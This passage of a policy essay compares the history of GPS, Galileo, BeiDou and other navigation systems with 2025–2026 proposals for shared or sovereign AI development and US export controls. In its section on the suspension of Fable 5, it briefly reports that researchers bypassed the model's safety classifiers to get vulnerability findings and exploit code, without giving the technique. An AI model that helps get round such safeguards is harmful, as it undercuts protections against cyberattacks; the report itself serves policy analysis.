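Taken literally, the story makes little sense, because GPS is a broadcast and there was no regional data to hand over. Any Indian soldier with a commercial receiver got the same degraded civil signal as Pakistani soldiers and civilian users elsewhere. The United States could not confine that degradation to Kashmir, and the Pentagon first reported in February 2000 that it could deny GPS regionally.

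A weaker version is plausible, in which India asked for access to the encrypted military signal, or for satellite images, and was turned down. The United States gave the keys to the military signal to allies, and it had imposed sanctions on India after the nuclear tests of 1998. A refusal would have hurt, because an error of 100 metres matters a great deal to artillery firing at a narrow ridge. But India would still have had the civil signal it was already using.

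The Kargil war came before India decided to build its own system, whereas China had already decided to build when it lost its missiles. The Indian government approved a seven-satellite regional system in 2006 and stressed that it would be under Indian control. It launched the satellites between 2013 and 2016, but the imported atomic clocks on several of them soon failed. In 2025 the government told parliament that only four satellites were still providing positions, the minimum needed for a fix. Indian users can fall back on GPS, which may be one reason the government has been slow to replace the failed satellites.

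### Britain's abandoned system

Britain lost its place in the Public Regulated Service (PRS), Galileo's encrypted signal, by leaving the EU. British companies had helped to build Galileo, but the EU would not let a non-member take part in the secure work on the same terms. In August 2018 the British government set aside £92 million to study building its own global system. Estimates of the full cost ranged from £3 billion to £5 billion.

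The government closed the study in September 2020 and said it would look at newer and cheaper ways of providing secure navigation instead of copying GPS and Galileo. Two months earlier it had agreed to pay about $500 million for a stake in OneWeb, whose low-orbit communications satellites were not designed for navigation.

Britain gave up less than the dispute over Galileo suggested. Its forces had never relied on PRS, Galileo's encrypted service, and they kept the encrypted GPS signal. Civilians kept the open signals of both GPS and Galileo. A British system would have cost several billion pounds and mainly provided independence from Washington, which Britain had managed without for decades. This is the clearest case of a government that could afford a rival system, considered one in detail and decided that the service it already had was good enough. But that service included the encrypted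 signal, which gave Britain much more than the free civil signal does.

### What separates the groups

The table includes states that built no system, chosen to differ in wealth and in relations with Washington. "Free access" means access to the civil GPS signal at the time of the main decision.

| State | Free access | Alliance with the US | Ability to pay | Military rivalry | What it built | Stated reason |
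|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | No in 1976, yes in 2001 | No | Low in the 1990s, then better | United States | Global system | Security, the economy, a leading role in navigation |
| European Union | Yes | Most members, through NATO | High | Russia, much less acute in 1999 | Global system | Control of services on which safety depends, and industry |
| China | Yes | No | Low in 1994, high by the 2000s | United States, over Taiwan | Regional, then global system | Independence from foreign systems |
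| Japan | Yes | Yes | High | China, North Korea | Regional supplement | Better coverage in cities and mountains |
| India | Yes | No | Moderate | Pakistan, China | Regional system | Indian control |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | High | North Korea | Regional system, unfinished | Precision, less dependence |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes, through NATO | High | Russia | A study only | Cheaper alternatives |
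| Canada | Yes | Yes, through NATO | High | Russia, at a distance | Nothing | No project to explain |
| Brazil | Yes | No defence treaty in force on the same footing as NATO | Moderate | None of note | Nothing | No project to explain |
| Iran | Yes | No | Low | United States, Israel | Nothing | No project to explain |

Free access cannot explain the differences between the states in the table, because all of them had it by the 1990s. Measuring its effect directly would require similar states without a free signal, and there are none. The comparison can only show for which states a free signal was not enough.

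The most obvious difference between the countries that built systems and those that did not is money. Every builder had a large economy by the time it finished, and of the ten largest economies today, all but Britain and Canada run a navigation system or own a share in one. Iran had as strong a motive as any country but lacked the means. Most governments could not have afforded a global system even if GPS had never been open to them.

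Among the states that could afford a global system, the rivals of the United States built one and most of its allies did not. Russia and China both built global systems with military signals because they wanted a signal that would work in a war against the United States. The exception among the allies was the Europeans, who could share the cost among many governments and wanted a say in running GPS that Washington refused. The regional builders all have a hostile neighbour with nuclear weapons, which helps to explain why they wanted their own systems more than Canada did.

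Ten states are too few to prove much about why some built their own systems and others did not. Four yes-or-no factors (free access, alliance, wealth and rivalry) make sixteen combinations, and the states in the table cover only a few of them. The cases also influenced one another, since GPS led to Galileo and Galileo led to Britain's study. The conclusions depend, too, on which non-builders are included. Israel is rich, closely tied to the United States and surrounded by enemies, but has no system of its own, which weakens the argument that hostile neighbours lead states to build.

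Free access therefore most likely influenced the middle group. It probably persuaded Japan to settle for a supplement to GPS for a long time and helped Britain decide to drop plans for its own system. Both were allies with other assurances from Washington, so the free signal explains only part of their decisions.

### The four systems today

GPS has 32 satellites in service, against the 24 it needs, and more than six billion users, according to *GPS Operations / Modernization Update*, a Space Force briefing from April (Mediate, 2026). The FAA calculated from satellite positions that GPS geometry over the continental United States met its standard for 99.9995 per cent of the time from July to September 2025, falling short for about 40 seconds.

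Galileo gained two satellites in 2026. The second entered service on 23 July, according to GIM International's *Two more satellites strengthen Europe's Galileo network* (2026), and the pair brought the total to 29, according to ESA's *Galileo's first Ariane 6 launch strengthens European resilience*. Europe has not always been able to launch Galileo satellites itself. ESA's *Two new Galileo satellites enter service* lists Russian Soyuz and American Falcon 9 rockets among the four kinds that have carried them.

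China has 50 operational BeiDou satellites, China Daily reported in March. The global system needs only 30, and the rest are older regional satellites and spares, so the total makes BeiDou look stronger than it is in comparisons with other systems.

| System | Satellites in 2026 | Basic civil accuracy | Free high-precision service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 32 | 3 m horizontally, 5 m vertically | None worldwide |
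| Galileo | 29 | A few metres | 20 cm horizontally, 40 cm vertically |
| BeiDou | 50 | Better than 10 m | Under 30 cm horizontally, in and around China |
| GLONASS | Officially complete, which means about 24 | About 8 m | None worldwide |

The basic figures are not directly comparable, because the GPS one describes what good receivers achieved in 2020 and the BeiDou one is closer to a guarantee. The high-precision services broadcast corrections to the satellites' orbits and clocks, and a suitable receiver takes some minutes to reach the better accuracy. CnTechPost's *China to upgrade BeiDou satellite network to boost global navigation services* (2026) gives the BeiDou figure. After a software upgrade of all 50 satellites in July, *BeiDou Navigation Satellite System Completes In-Orbit Upgrade* (Tianjiangshuo, 2026) reported accuracy of better than a metre, presumably for the precise service.

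Most users never choose between these systems, because many modern phones combine all of them. Weeden counts more than two dozen compatible civil signals. A GPS satellite is above the horizon for about 38 per cent of the Earth's surface, so with 32 satellites the average user has 12 above the horizon. If buildings hide three-quarters of those, only 3 of the four needed for a position remain. Adding Galileo, GLONASS and the 24 BeiDou satellites in similar orbits raises the average to about 42, which leaves 10 visible among the same buildings. Each system keeps its own time, so the receiver may have to solve for as many as four clock errors as well as its three coordinates, but 10 satellites are enough for that.

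### Why one jammer blocks them all

Those extra satellites help much less against interference, because operators have placed their civil signals close together in frequency since the 2004 agreement between the United States and Europe. GPS, Galileo and BeiDou all broadcast a civil signal centred on 1,575.42 megahertz, and GLONASS broadcasts one at a slightly higher frequency.

A GPS receiver gets only about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts from a satellite. A jammer of power P at a distance d, with nothing in the way, delivers

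P · (λ / 4πd)²

where λ is the wavelength, 19 centimetres at this frequency. One watt from 10 kilometres away comes to 2.3 × 10⁻¹² watts, some 16,000 times the strength of the satellite signal and more than an ordinary receiver can tolerate. The other systems' signals arrive at roughly the same strength, so the noise drowns them too.

A state can make receivers more resistant to jamming with antennas that ignore signals from the jammer's direction. The PNT Advisory Board (2024), the outside experts who advise the US government on positioning, navigation and timing (PNT), says in its slides that such antennas can shrink the area a jammer affects by a factor of up to 100,000. That would cut the jammer's reach by a factor of about 300. American export controls restrict the sale of these antennas.

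Spoofing is possible because anyone can read the specifications of the civil signals and imitate them. In July 2025 Galileo began adding a digital signature to its open data message, which lets a receiver check where the data came from. The signature does nothing against jamming, and many receivers don't yet check it.

The International Air Transport Association reported that losses of GPS signal on aircraft rose by 220 per cent between 2021 and 2024. Sweden's transport agency counted 733 incidents in the first eight months of 2025, against 55 in all of 2023. Much of this interference comes from armed forces trying to stop drones and missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What the Space Force Is Eyeing for Its Future GPS Enterprise* describes jamming and spoofing as ubiquitous in Ukraine and Russia, and in recent operations in Iran.

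### The warning of 2024

In July 2024 the advisory board's chairman, the retired admiral Thad Allen, told the deputy secretaries who oversee GPS that it was falling behind Galileo and BeiDou. Allen (2024), in *Report of the 30th National Space-based PNT Advisory Board Meeting*, wrote that GPS was more vulnerable to jamming and spoofing than systems with more robust signals, and called BeiDou's improvements an element of soft power. He blamed low political priority and a structure in which many agencies had to agree on everything. The board has an interest in making its subject seem urgent, but it was criticising the government that appoints it.

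The board's most immediate request was for the operators to mark L5 "healthy" by September 2024, with a warning that people used it at their own risk. L5 is the civil signal for safety uses that Vice President Gore announced in 1999. It is stronger than the original civil signal and uses a different frequency, so a jammer has to cover both. Satellites were already broadcasting it, but the ground system could not monitor it properly, so the operators marked it "unhealthy", which tells receivers to ignore it.

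They had not done so by April 2026. Mediate lists L5 as unhealthy and another newer civil signal, L2C, as usable only at the user's risk, so the original signal is the only fully operational one. Full L5 service needs 24 satellites that carry the signal. Twenty-one did in October, according to The Vanguard USA's *SDA Tranche 1 launch targets Oct. 10 as GPS moves off OCX* (2026), and the next satellite model will not start launching until 2028.

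The ground system was the worse problem. On 17 April 2026 the Pentagon cancelled OCX, the control system meant to run the newest satellites, after spending about $6.27 billion. The officer in charge of GPS operations explains in the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026) that tests had revealed problems that would put existing military and civil services at risk. The Space Force will upgrade the old system instead. By October it had awarded $199 million in contracts for the upgrade. None of them covered L5, but it expected to award some for L5 soon.

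Military users are waiting as well. Some American aircraft and vehicles may not be fully equipped for M-code, the modern encrypted signal, until the 2040s, according to an October report by GAO, the congressional auditor, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *GAO finds Pentagon GPS backup efforts fragmented* (2026). So the warning had little visible effect in its first two years. GPS still works extremely well as a satellite service, but its weakness is that the government improves it slowly.

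Rival systems did not obviously speed up GPS modernisation, though in theory competition should have. Bush's 2004 policy promised civil services that would match or exceed foreign ones, but the delays all came after Galileo and BeiDou were well under way.

### What the United States lost and gained

The clearest loss for the United States is in a war with China, where it could once have hoped to leave Chinese missiles without satellite guidance. China's forces now have their own encrypted signal from BeiDou, and American forces would have to jam that signal or attack the system itself. Washington has also lost influence over third countries, such as Pakistan, whose armed forces can use BeiDou. China has exported BeiDou services and products to more than 140 countries and regions, according to an industry white paper reported in Henan Provincial Government's *China's satellite navigation industry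 reports growth in 2025* (2026).

The leverage the United States lost never mattered much in peacetime, because denying the civil signal worldwide would have hurt Americans too, and regional jamming still works against every system's civil signals.

Ordinary Americans benefit from the rival systems every day, because their operators copied the American practice of giving civil signals away. The systems also back each other up. In July 2019 a fault on the ground stopped Galileo's services for about a week, and most people with phones noticed nothing because GPS was still working. Americans would benefit in the same way if GPS failed. GAO found that the armed forces were developing backups that included receivers that use satellites other than GPS.

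Allen's board went further and advised federal agencies to install receivers that use both GPS and Galileo. If President Clinton's advisers had succeeded in discouraging Galileo, the board would have had no allied system to recommend. The board did not recommend BeiDou, so a rival system's usefulness as a backup depends on who owns it.

In 1999 the European Commission argued that two independent systems would back each other up well enough for satellites alone to support uses on which lives depend, so governments could retire some ground equipment. A second system does protect against a failed satellite or control centre, but not against a jammer that blocks both systems at once. China has kept building on the ground and, according to Allen's memo, has a network of 295 timing centres and 20,000 kilometres of optical fibre. The United States had no comparable national network. *Conservative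 Groups Push For Ground-Based Navigation Tech* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 conservative, technology and national security groups were still urging the Trump administration to support a ground-based backup.

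## 2025 and 2026: offers of shared AI access and national AI programmes

American officials hoped in the 1990s that a free GPS signal would keep other states from building their own navigation satellites. Some researchers now make a similar proposal for advanced AI, but they would give other states shares and votes in the leading project as well as use of its products. Others advise governments to build a joint project of their own. Most governments have neither a share in the leading project nor a joint one, and they depend heavily on American companies, whose terms Washington can change, as it did overnight in June 2026.

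### Shares and votes in a leading project

The sharing proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the research group Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, draws on a satellite system older than GPS. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. Members contributed capital and received satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to inventions and technical data. Their votes were proportional to their use, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the vote at first. A limit on new members' votes guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent.

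For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes, which required some European support. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for ever.

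The United States shared control of one satellite system a generation before it refused to share control of GPS, but not all of its earlier reasons applied to GPS. According to Forethought, it wanted a quick victory in the space race and the goodwill of developing countries, and it needed foreign governments to allow ground stations on their territory. Anyone with a receiver can use GPS, so the United States never needed such permission for it.

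Intelsat had a near-monopoly of international communications satellites for more than a decade, and its Soviet competitor, Intersputnik, stayed small. Shared votes were only part of the reason. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival but found that they lacked the technology, and the first agreements ruled out regional systems anyway. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and made regional systems easier to set up, and by the 1980s European and Arab systems were competing with Intelsat. Armed forces had set up their own satellites, so the Intelsat case doesn't show whether a share in a commercial system would satisfy a government that wanted a military one.

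Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". It is a working note, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which the chip industry depends on. The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other eight founders would together own 15 per cent. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy 23 per cent, and the remaining 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing".

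Only countries would vote. Most questions would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Deploying a model, changing the basic goals the project gives it, or releasing its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. If countries bought all the shares on sale, the founders together would have 67 per cent of the votes, barely enough to meet the threshold. The United States would therefore often need support from outside the founding group as well.

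The other founders could also physically stop the United States from breaking the agreement. Half of the data centres would be outside American territory, and every founding government would have access to kill switches for them. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, who could unlock them only if six agreed. GPS has no comparable system of shared control.

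A country outside the project would be in good standing if it stopped training frontier models, the most capable ones of the day. In return it would get cheap but restricted access, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that the members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and some shares. The project would divide half of these shares equally among the countries in good standing and half in proportion to population. If every country qualified, Brazil, with about 2.6 per cent of the world's people, would own roughly 0.16 per cent of the project. It would have no seat on the board unless it also supplied more than 1 per cent of the investment.

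Under Forethought's plan, countries that kept training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade. American satellite policy never included such a penalty, so Russia and China could build their own satellites and still use GPS. If the plan did deter rivals, the penalty might be a bigger reason than the shares.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a model closer to the present arrangement. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world, including rival governments, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could forbid them to sell a product, but would promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom thinks established property law may be more robust than a new institution created for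 AGI. He also wants powerful people in many countries to have a financial interest in protecting the companies.

Shareholders would get profits and votes, but their votes might have little influence. In Bostrom's illustration, an ordinary share has one vote and a special share, which could go to the founders, has 1,000. If 1 per cent of all shares were special and the rest were ordinary, the special shares would have 91 per cent of the votes.

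Bostrom thinks that under his model a rival such as China might still develop its own AI, even if it owned many shares and trusted Washington to respect them, because Washington could refuse to sell it the most capable systems. Owning shares might make rivals less hurried or less ambitious, and it might be enough to stop them racing if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous. His main argument is that an American government monopoly would give rivals an even stronger reason to compete.

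| Arrangement | Access | Profit | Votes | Power to stop the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Free civil signal | None | None | None |
| Intelsat, 1964 terms | Satellite service, for a charge | Return on investment | By use, with an American majority | Allies could block some decisions and delay others |
| Forethought's project, for founders | Full membership | By shares owned | By shares owned, with an American majority | Votes on major decisions, kill switches, a part of the encrypted weights |
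| Forethought's project, for non-members in good standing | Cheap but restricted | A very small share | Negligible | None |
| Bostrom's model, for foreign shareholders | As customers, if the host allows exports | By shares owned | By class of share | Little, unless data centres are on their territory |

### Projects without the leader

Other researchers advise the countries that would receive such offers not to wait. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers", countries with strong AI researchers and some computing power but too little to compete alone, build frontier models together. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent.

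In their view, such countries must otherwise choose between depending on foreign AI and falling behind economically and militarily as others use it. If they adopt American or Chinese models, the supplier's side could copy their sensitive data, hold back the best models, or degrade or cut off the service, and the models would bring their developers' values with them.

The European Commission's main reasons for Galileo in 1999 were control, the risk of future fees and the prospects of European industry, and Abecassis and colleagues raise all three. They worry about losing service, about worse terms of trade, and about industries that have to accept whatever price a foreign supplier sets. Like the Commission, they warn that the chance to act will soon pass. Their fears about data and values are new, because a GPS satellite cannot collect its users' data and a position on a map carries no values.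 The Commission asked Washington for a share in GPS before it recommended a separate system, but Abecassis and colleagues don't propose a similar step.

They project that the cost of the largest training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cost of the largest cluster of chips will rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period. These projections assume that the costs keep growing at their past rates of 2.4 and 1.9 times a year, and they acknowledge that other forecasters expect much higher costs. They count more than €20 billion in EU commitments. The EU planned five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 specialised AI chips by 2027. In October 2025, the members of the G7 group of rich democracies, excluding the United States, had the equivalent of about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the United States had more than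 a million.

Some of their optimism is doubtful. They write that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who emigrated and now work for American companies, and many of them may not want to go home. They also concede that in practice the computing power would come from American-made chips, so a partnership could own its models and still need the US government's permission to train the next ones.

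Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) summarises a brief by Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle, who propose an international laboratory with public and private partners. Their precedent is Airbus, which European governments set up because no single European company could compete with Boeing. They are less concerned with security than Abecassis and colleagues are, and stress that governments are spending billions on separate national projects without reaching the frontier, and that AI could be a public good.

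Forethought lists an "Airbus for AGI" among the threats allies could use to persuade the United States to share its project. It thinks the threat need not be very credible, because the allies would be asking for fairly little. Galileo may have begun partly as such a threat, but it did not get Europe a vote in running GPS.

### American terms of access

On 7 May 2025 OpenAI announced a programme called OpenAI for Countries. According to AFP's *OpenAI offers to help countries build AI systems* (2025), the company would help other countries build data centres on their own territory and would adapt ChatGPT to their languages and cultures, in coordination with the US government. Partner countries would pay part of the cost and invest in Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States. OpenAI presented the programme as an alternative to "authoritarian versions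 of AI", at a time when the Chinese company DeepSeek was offering capable models at a lower price. AFP mentions no role for partner countries in decisions about the models.

American policy supported such exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American AI abroad, from chips to models, partly to keep other countries from depending on systems from America's adversaries. The department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), still described the government as "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology" when it announced new restrictions on 15 November 2026. President Clinton's 1996 policy had similarly promoted GPS while preparing to deny access to it.

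The new rule covers remote use of computing power as well as the chips themselves. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows is supplying large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 760 H100 chips, a small fraction of what a frontier developer uses.

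The rule also applies to chips that foreign owners already have. If a data centre abroad starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold, its operator must get an American licence. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government fears that the chips will reach China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for qualifying customers with American headquarters. An American company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can, which tends to make Malaysia a host for foreign AI.

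Access to the models comes in tiers. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software against attack. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their safeguards differ.

Fable 5 uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to check requests and answers for anything that could help with a cyberattack. If they find something, they stop Fable 5 from responding, and an older model handles the request. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who finds a small gap in them still doesn't reach the dangerous abilities. Mythos 5 has fewer of these restrictions, a division similar to the one between the civil and military GPS signals.

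US allies can wait longer than Americans for access to the most advanced AI models. According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), the EU got access to an earlier Mythos model about two months after Anthropic began sharing it with a small group of American organisations.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality at login, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

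The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later said that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and reported that several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and that all of them could write the code. It had an obvious interest in that result. It also reported that government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

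The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day, with an additional classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic was still working with the government on Mythos 5 access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

Observers disagree about what Washington wanted from the order. AI Frontiers considers it plausible that the government meant to stop Fable 5 for everybody and used export law because it was available. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) presents the order as part of the American effort to contain China. The Council thinks Washington also wanted to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Anthropic's account mentions neither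 aim, and the government has published too little to settle the question.

The Council also cites earlier cases in which American sanctions cut people off from digital services. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. The June 2026 order went much further because it applied to citizens of every other country, including allies.

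Most foreign customers lost little in those weeks. AI Frontiers points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it considers comparable to Fable 5, stayed on sale, and that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their administration. Cyber defenders had fewer substitutes. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that within a week more than 100 senior American and allied experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

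### What governments did

European leaders first tried to get access back. At the G7 summit on 17 June, President Emmanuel Macron discussed ways to supply the most advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The European Commission asked that the controls not discriminate against partners, Euronews reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

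Others used the episode to argue for independence. The French AI and Digital Council called on France and Europe to build up their own frontier research and give it some of their public computing power. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the episode had raised the issue of technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Volt Europa's *Statement on export controls for Anthropic Fable 5* compares the order to American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which the party regards as a strategic mistake.

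The main programmes were older than the suspension.

| State | Programme | Size | Stated motive | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | National plan of 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Nearly $100 billion of AI infrastructure spending in 2025, public and private | Economic growth and national security | Before the American chip controls of 2022 |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, March 2024 | About $1.25 billion over five years | Technological self-reliance | Before the suspension |
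| European Union | AI factories and gigafactories | More than €20 billion | Computing power for European developers | Before the suspension |
| European Union | Technology sovereignty proposals, June 2026 | Mostly rules and support for cloud services and chips | Technology that meets Europe's own requirements | About ten days before the suspension |
| United Arab Emirates | Its own open-weight models from 2023, then a campus of data centres with American companies from May 2025 | Up to five gigawatts of electrical power | An economy less dependent on oil | The campus followed American limits on chip sales to the Gulf |

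China's AI programme resembles BeiDou in that the government decided to pursue it well before Washington restricted China's access to chips. The restrictions then gave it another reason. The United Arab Emirates trains its own models but also accepts American companies on its territory in exchange for better access to chips.

DigiconAsia reports that the suspension strengthened European officials who already wanted binding sovereignty rules instead of voluntary pledges. The German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic research organisation, writes in *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* that the EU had drawn up its proposals because it feared that the White House might cut off critical services. Less than two weeks later the White House did something close to that, so the fear seems to have been reasonable.

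Funding has been harder to secure. AI Frontiers noted a week after the suspension that the EU had scaled down its gigafactory plans and repeatedly delayed a law on cloud services and AI. Meta planned to spend $125 billion on infrastructure in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and still had not matched OpenAI or Anthropic. eWeek's *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Push Gains Urgency After Anthropic Restrictions* cites an estimate by an executive at Capgemini, a French technology company, that European cloud services can cost up to 40 per cent more than the alternatives. France has nevertheless started requiring civil servants to use a French video-conferencing system instead of Zoom or Microsoft Teams.

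### Models that nobody can switch off

Some developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone with enough chips can run these open-weight models without the developer's help. Neither the developer nor its government can remotely switch off a copy on someone else's computer, a protection that GPS users have never had. A state that could rely on such models would have less reason to train its own.

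How much it would give up depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. Abecassis and colleagues estimated the general lag in late 2025 at more than six months, but wrote that some open models were only three months behind in certain abilities. AI Frontiers described open models in June 2026 as "only months behind". In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer known for open-weight models, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. The tasks were fairly easy, so this doesn't show that the two models were equally capable.

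Most businesses can tolerate a lag of a few months, and they often prefer a cheaper model that is good enough for the task. The lag matters more in cyber defence, where an attacker with a newer model may find a weakness first. Licences can also restrict use. Abecassis and colleagues note that Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits most military uses, though a government at war might well ignore it.

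The greater worry for a country that relies on open models is that developers may stop publishing them. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for an end to publication once open models become dangerous enough, which would let the gap widen. The French AI and Digital Council sees growing distrust of open models in the US government, and mentions a bill before Congress that could limit the sharing of weights. Washington can't stop Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open models, from sharing theirs, but it can make their work harder. The Council thinks DeepSeek and others almost certainly closed much of the gap through distillation, which requires access to American models. Chinese developers also need chips, and since November they have found it harder to rent American ones abroad.

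## How far the GPS record applies to AI

A government that can use someone else's satellites or AI models for nothing still has to decide whether to build its own. Very roughly, it builds if

D + p·L + G > C

Here D is the everyday value of its own system minus that of the free one, p is the chance in any year that the free system's owner denies it access, L is its loss if that happens, G is the gain to its industry, and C is the yearly cost of building and running a system.

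Free access shrinks D, since a good free service leaves little to improve on. It does not change p, which depends on the owner's interests and on how easily the owner can cut people off. It probably increases L, because companies and armies come to depend on the free service. A leader that gives its system away to deter a rival weakens one of the rival's reasons to build its own but may strengthen another.

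The rule leaves out prestige and assumes that a state is a single actor that weighs costs and benefits carefully, which was certainly not true of the European Union in 2001. The term p·L should also count only the denials that an independent system would avoid, because a jammer that blocks both systems gives no reason to build the second one.

### Galileo as insurance against losing GPS

Published European figures allow a rough test of the rule, though the European Commission did not do this calculation itself.

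In 1999 the European Commission expected Galileo to cost €2.2 billion to €2.95 billion to build, plus €140 million to €205 million a year to operate it and replace satellites. Spread over 20 years, construction would cost €110 million to €148 million a year, for a total of about €250 million to €350 million a year. Borrowing the construction money at 5 per cent would bring the total to about €320 million to €440 million a year. In November 2000 the Commission raised its estimates to €3.25 billion for construction and €220 million a year for running costs, or about €380 million a year before interest.

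Galileo's real cost was much higher. By the time it failed for a week in 2019, it had taken two decades and cost €13 billion, according to the columnist Leonid Bershidsky. That is an average of €650 million a year for a system that had been offering services for less than three years.

It is harder to say what Europe would have lost without GPS. A detailed British estimate exists, but it dates from two decades after the plan. In *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2021), the consultancy London Economics estimated that satellite navigation was worth £13.62 billion a year to Britain, and that a week without any of the satellite systems would cost £7.64 billion. A week's outage would therefore cancel more than half of a year's benefit, presumably because people who rely on satellites have no substitute ready. The full report (London Economics, 2023) attributed 87.6 per cent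 of the loss to the emergency services, shipping and road transport.

Europe in 1999 depended on satellites far less. But the European Commission forecast that GPS alone would bring European companies and users €154 billion from 2005 to 2023, or about €8.1 billion a year. If a week without GPS had cancelled the same share of a year's benefit as in Britain, Europe would have lost about €4.5 billion. The two estimates define benefits differently, so this figure could easily be several times too high or too low.

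The table also includes a much lower and a much higher figure. The lower one assumes that a week without GPS costs only a week's share of the forecast benefit. The higher one scales the recent British loss up to the EU's economy, which is five or six times as large as Britain's.

| Loss from a week without GPS | How often such a week must happen to cover €250–350 million a year | How often to cover €650 million a year |
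|---|---|---|
| €0.16 billion | About twice a year | About four times a year |
| €4.5 billion | Every 13 to 18 years | Every 7 years |
| €50 billion | Every 140 to 200 years | Every 75 years or so |

On the middle figure, Galileo was worth its planned cost as insurance only if Europe expected to lose GPS for a week about once every 15 years. The United States has never switched GPS off, and American officials called a shutdown inconceivable, except for local jamming during a war, according to SpaceNews. After 2004 such jamming could have blocked Galileo too. Fear of an ordinary civilian outage therefore can't have justified the project at its planned cost, and still less at its real cost. Europe must have built Galileo for security or industrial reasons.

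The bottom row describes Europe today better than Europe in 1999. After decades of free navigation, a roughly one-in-a-hundred chance each year of losing GPS is enough to justify even Galileo's actual cost. The free signal did much to make a backup worth buying.

Industrial gains alone could have justified Galileo if the forecasts were right. The European Commission expected it to add €82 billion in sales and user benefits from 2005 to 2023, or about €4.3 billion a year. That is at least 12 times the planned yearly cost and more than six times the actual one. But the Commission counted turnover, which is much larger than profit, and did not allow for the people and money that would otherwise have been used elsewhere. Even so, a sixth of the forecast gain would have covered the actual cost.

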